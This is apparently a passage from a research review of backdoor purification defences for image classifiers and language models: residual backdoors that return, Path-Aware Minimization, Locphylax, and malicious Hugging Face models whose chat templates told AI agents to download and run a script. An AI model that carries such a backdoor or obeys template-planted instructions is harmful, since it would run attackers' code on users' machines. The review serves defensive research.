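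All five standard purification methods failed this test. Networks purified by adversarial neuron pruning regained about 82 points of ASR on average, and those purified by feature shift tuning, the group's earlier defence, regained about 85. Clean networks did not learn the backdoor from so little data. The later experiments by Zhu, Wei and colleagues gave similar results. Min and colleagues also showed that an attacker can sometimes reactivate a residual backdoor by querying the purified model, without changing its weights.

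For comparison, they fine-tuned backdoored networks on real triggered images with correct labels, which requires knowing the trigger. On ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate, the average ASR fell to 1.34% and rose only to 2.22% after retraining. The backdoor can therefore be removed much more thoroughly than it is by the usual methods.

The researchers explain the difference by mixing the backdoored and purified weights in varying proportions. With ordinary purification, more than 20% of the attack success rate returned before the backdoored weights made up half the mixture. With purification using the true trigger, the attack success rate stayed near zero until they made up over 80%. Ordinary purification thus stops soon after the trigger fails, at a point where a little training can restore the backdoor.

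Their defence, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to move further away. It reconstructs approximate triggers and fine-tunes on them with correct labels, together with clean images. At each step, it calculates the gradient a distance $\rho$ back toward the backdoored weights $\theta_B$:

$$\min_\theta\; L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_B-\theta}{\|\theta_B-\theta\|_2}\right)$$

The backdoor is stronger at that point, so its gradient keeps pushing the weights away after the backdoor has stopped working at $\theta$. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the average ASR was 2.24% after purification and 4.55% after retraining. On Tiny-ImageNet, retraining raised it from 1.56% to 7.48%. The researchers chose different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. A defender who does not know the attack could not do this, but they report that results changed little for $\rho$ above 0.3.

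Min and colleagues tested only four ordinary data-poisoning attacks, none designed for durability. Their defence may not work against Grond, because it depends on triggers reconstructed by a method called BTI-DBF. When Xu and colleagues used BTI-DBF to purify Grond networks, the networks still classified 99.00% of triggered images as the target class.

### The choice of clean data

Most purification experiments give the defender clean images from the same collection that the attacker used. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared purification using images from the network's own training set, similar images held out from training, brightened images, synthetic images and, for CIFAR-10, images from an outside source. Each set was 5% the size of the original training data.

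Defences that used images from the training set preserved clean accuracy best but did not always remove the backdoor. For example, plain fine-tuning on these images worked poorly against the Blended attack, while fine-tuning on unseen images worked better. The researchers suggest that less familiar data push the weights further from their backdoored values.

That extra movement can also damage the network. After plain fine-tuning on held-out CIFAR-10 images, a BadNets classifier had a clean accuracy of 88.72% and an ASR of 1.90%. Fine-tuning on outside images gave a similar ASR, 1.67%, but a clean accuracy of only 76.42%. On Tiny-ImageNet, FT-SAM with synthetic images left a BadNets classifier with a clean accuracy of 15.39%.

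To limit the damage, Wei and colleagues adjust each image slightly before fine-tuning so that the backdoored network classifies it more confidently. This raised clean accuracy with the outside images from 76.42% to 85.06%, and from 15.39% to 39.62% in the Tiny-ImageNet case. The ASR sometimes rose a little, probably because fine-tuning changes the weights less when the network already classifies the images confidently.

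The experiments covered seven ordinary attacks but none designed to resist removal. Sequential Backdoor Learning relies partly on the network already fitting the defender's data, so outside images might work better against it than familiar ones, though they might also greatly reduce accuracy. Adjusting the images to make them more familiar could then help the backdoor survive.

### Locphylax: merging unknown backdoors with known ones

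The Locphylax defence for language models starts by adding backdoors. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) noticed that when they planted new backdoors in a model that already had one, the old trigger often began to produce the new reply. Prompts with the old trigger also moved close to prompts with the new triggers in the model's last layer.

The defender first trains the model on clean examples and on two triggers of its own, both linked to the same harmless reply. An additional loss pulls the two together. If $h_i$ is the last-layer representation of prompt $i$, $I_k$ the set of $n_k$ prompts with trigger $k$, $\mu_k$ the average representation for that trigger and $\mu_{k'}$ the average for the other one, this loss is

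$$L_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in I_k}\Big(\|h_i-\mu_k\|^2+\|h_i-\mu_{k'}\|^2\Big)$$

The defender then fine-tunes the model to answer correctly when prompts contain the defender's own triggers. If the unknown trigger now leads to the same reply through the same internal route, this training should correct the model's response to it too. The formula does not include the unknown trigger, so the method depends on the merging that Lin and colleagues observed, which is not guaranteed.

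Experiments on the models' attention heads support the explanation. Before the new backdoors were added, disabling a single head in the layer most important to the old trigger lowered that trigger's success rate by about 40% on average. Afterwards, its most important layer was a different one, shared with the new triggers, and disabling a head there lowered its success rate by about 94%.

The main tests used film reviews and three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The planted behaviour was a harmless extra word at the start of the answer. Each cell shows the ASR after plain fine-tuning, then the ASR after Locphylax.

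| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word | 1.60% / 0.64% | 78.61% / 7.50% | 86.00% / 8.25% |
| Short phrase | 22.80% / 9.20% | 100% / 0% | 84.73% / 0% |
| Long passage | 100% / 7.80% | 92.25% / 1.25% | 98.00% / 5.00% |

The paper's headline average ASR of 4.41% is the mean of the nine Locphylax results in this table. In other tests, the defence kept ASR to at most 8.25% for backdoors planted through human-feedback training and through BadEdit. It did less well when the trigger was a type of sentence structure instead of particular words, with 23.07% of harmful requests still succeeding.

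Huang, Puri and colleagues had less success overwriting unknown backdoors in agents, partly because the old trigger sometimes caused the new backdoor's action. Locphylax is designed to exploit this, since its second stage trains the model not to take the new action. It would probably not help where the old trigger still produces its original action after the first stage.

Of these three lines of defence research, only Locphylax was tested against anything connected with attacks built for durability. Lin and colleagues used the long trigger passage from Cao, Cao and Chen, who had designed such triggers to survive safety training. But they planted it by ordinary fine-tuning and with a different behaviour, so they did not test the original attack. BadEdit had also survived fine-tuning in its designers' experiments. The tests did not include P-Trojan or BAD-BOOM, and Grond attacks image classifiers.

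### Evidence from publicly distributed models

Recent reports of malicious models describe simpler methods. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. The scan found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total. In two of them, the end of the model file contained an added Windows program for controlling the victim's computer remotely.

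The attackers also altered the file's chat template, a short script that the user's software applies to every prompt. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), an update to the template made the two models begin every reply with a command that unpacks and runs the hidden program. The other three models instructed AI agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a certain common phrase.

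That phrase works like a trigger, but the instruction is in the template, not the weights, so fine-tuning the weights would leave it in place. Replacing the template with a trusted one would remove it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November 2026, but a copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models.

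None of these reports describes a backdoor trained into a model's weights, let alone one engineered to survive fine-tuning. Researchers have openly shared models with known backdoors for study, and Lin and colleagues used two of them. The absence of a known criminal case is weak evidence that none exists, because neither ordinary accuracy tests nor searches of model files for attached programs and suspicious templates can reveal a backdoor in the weights. It is unknown how often, if ever, attackers have released a model with such a backdoor.
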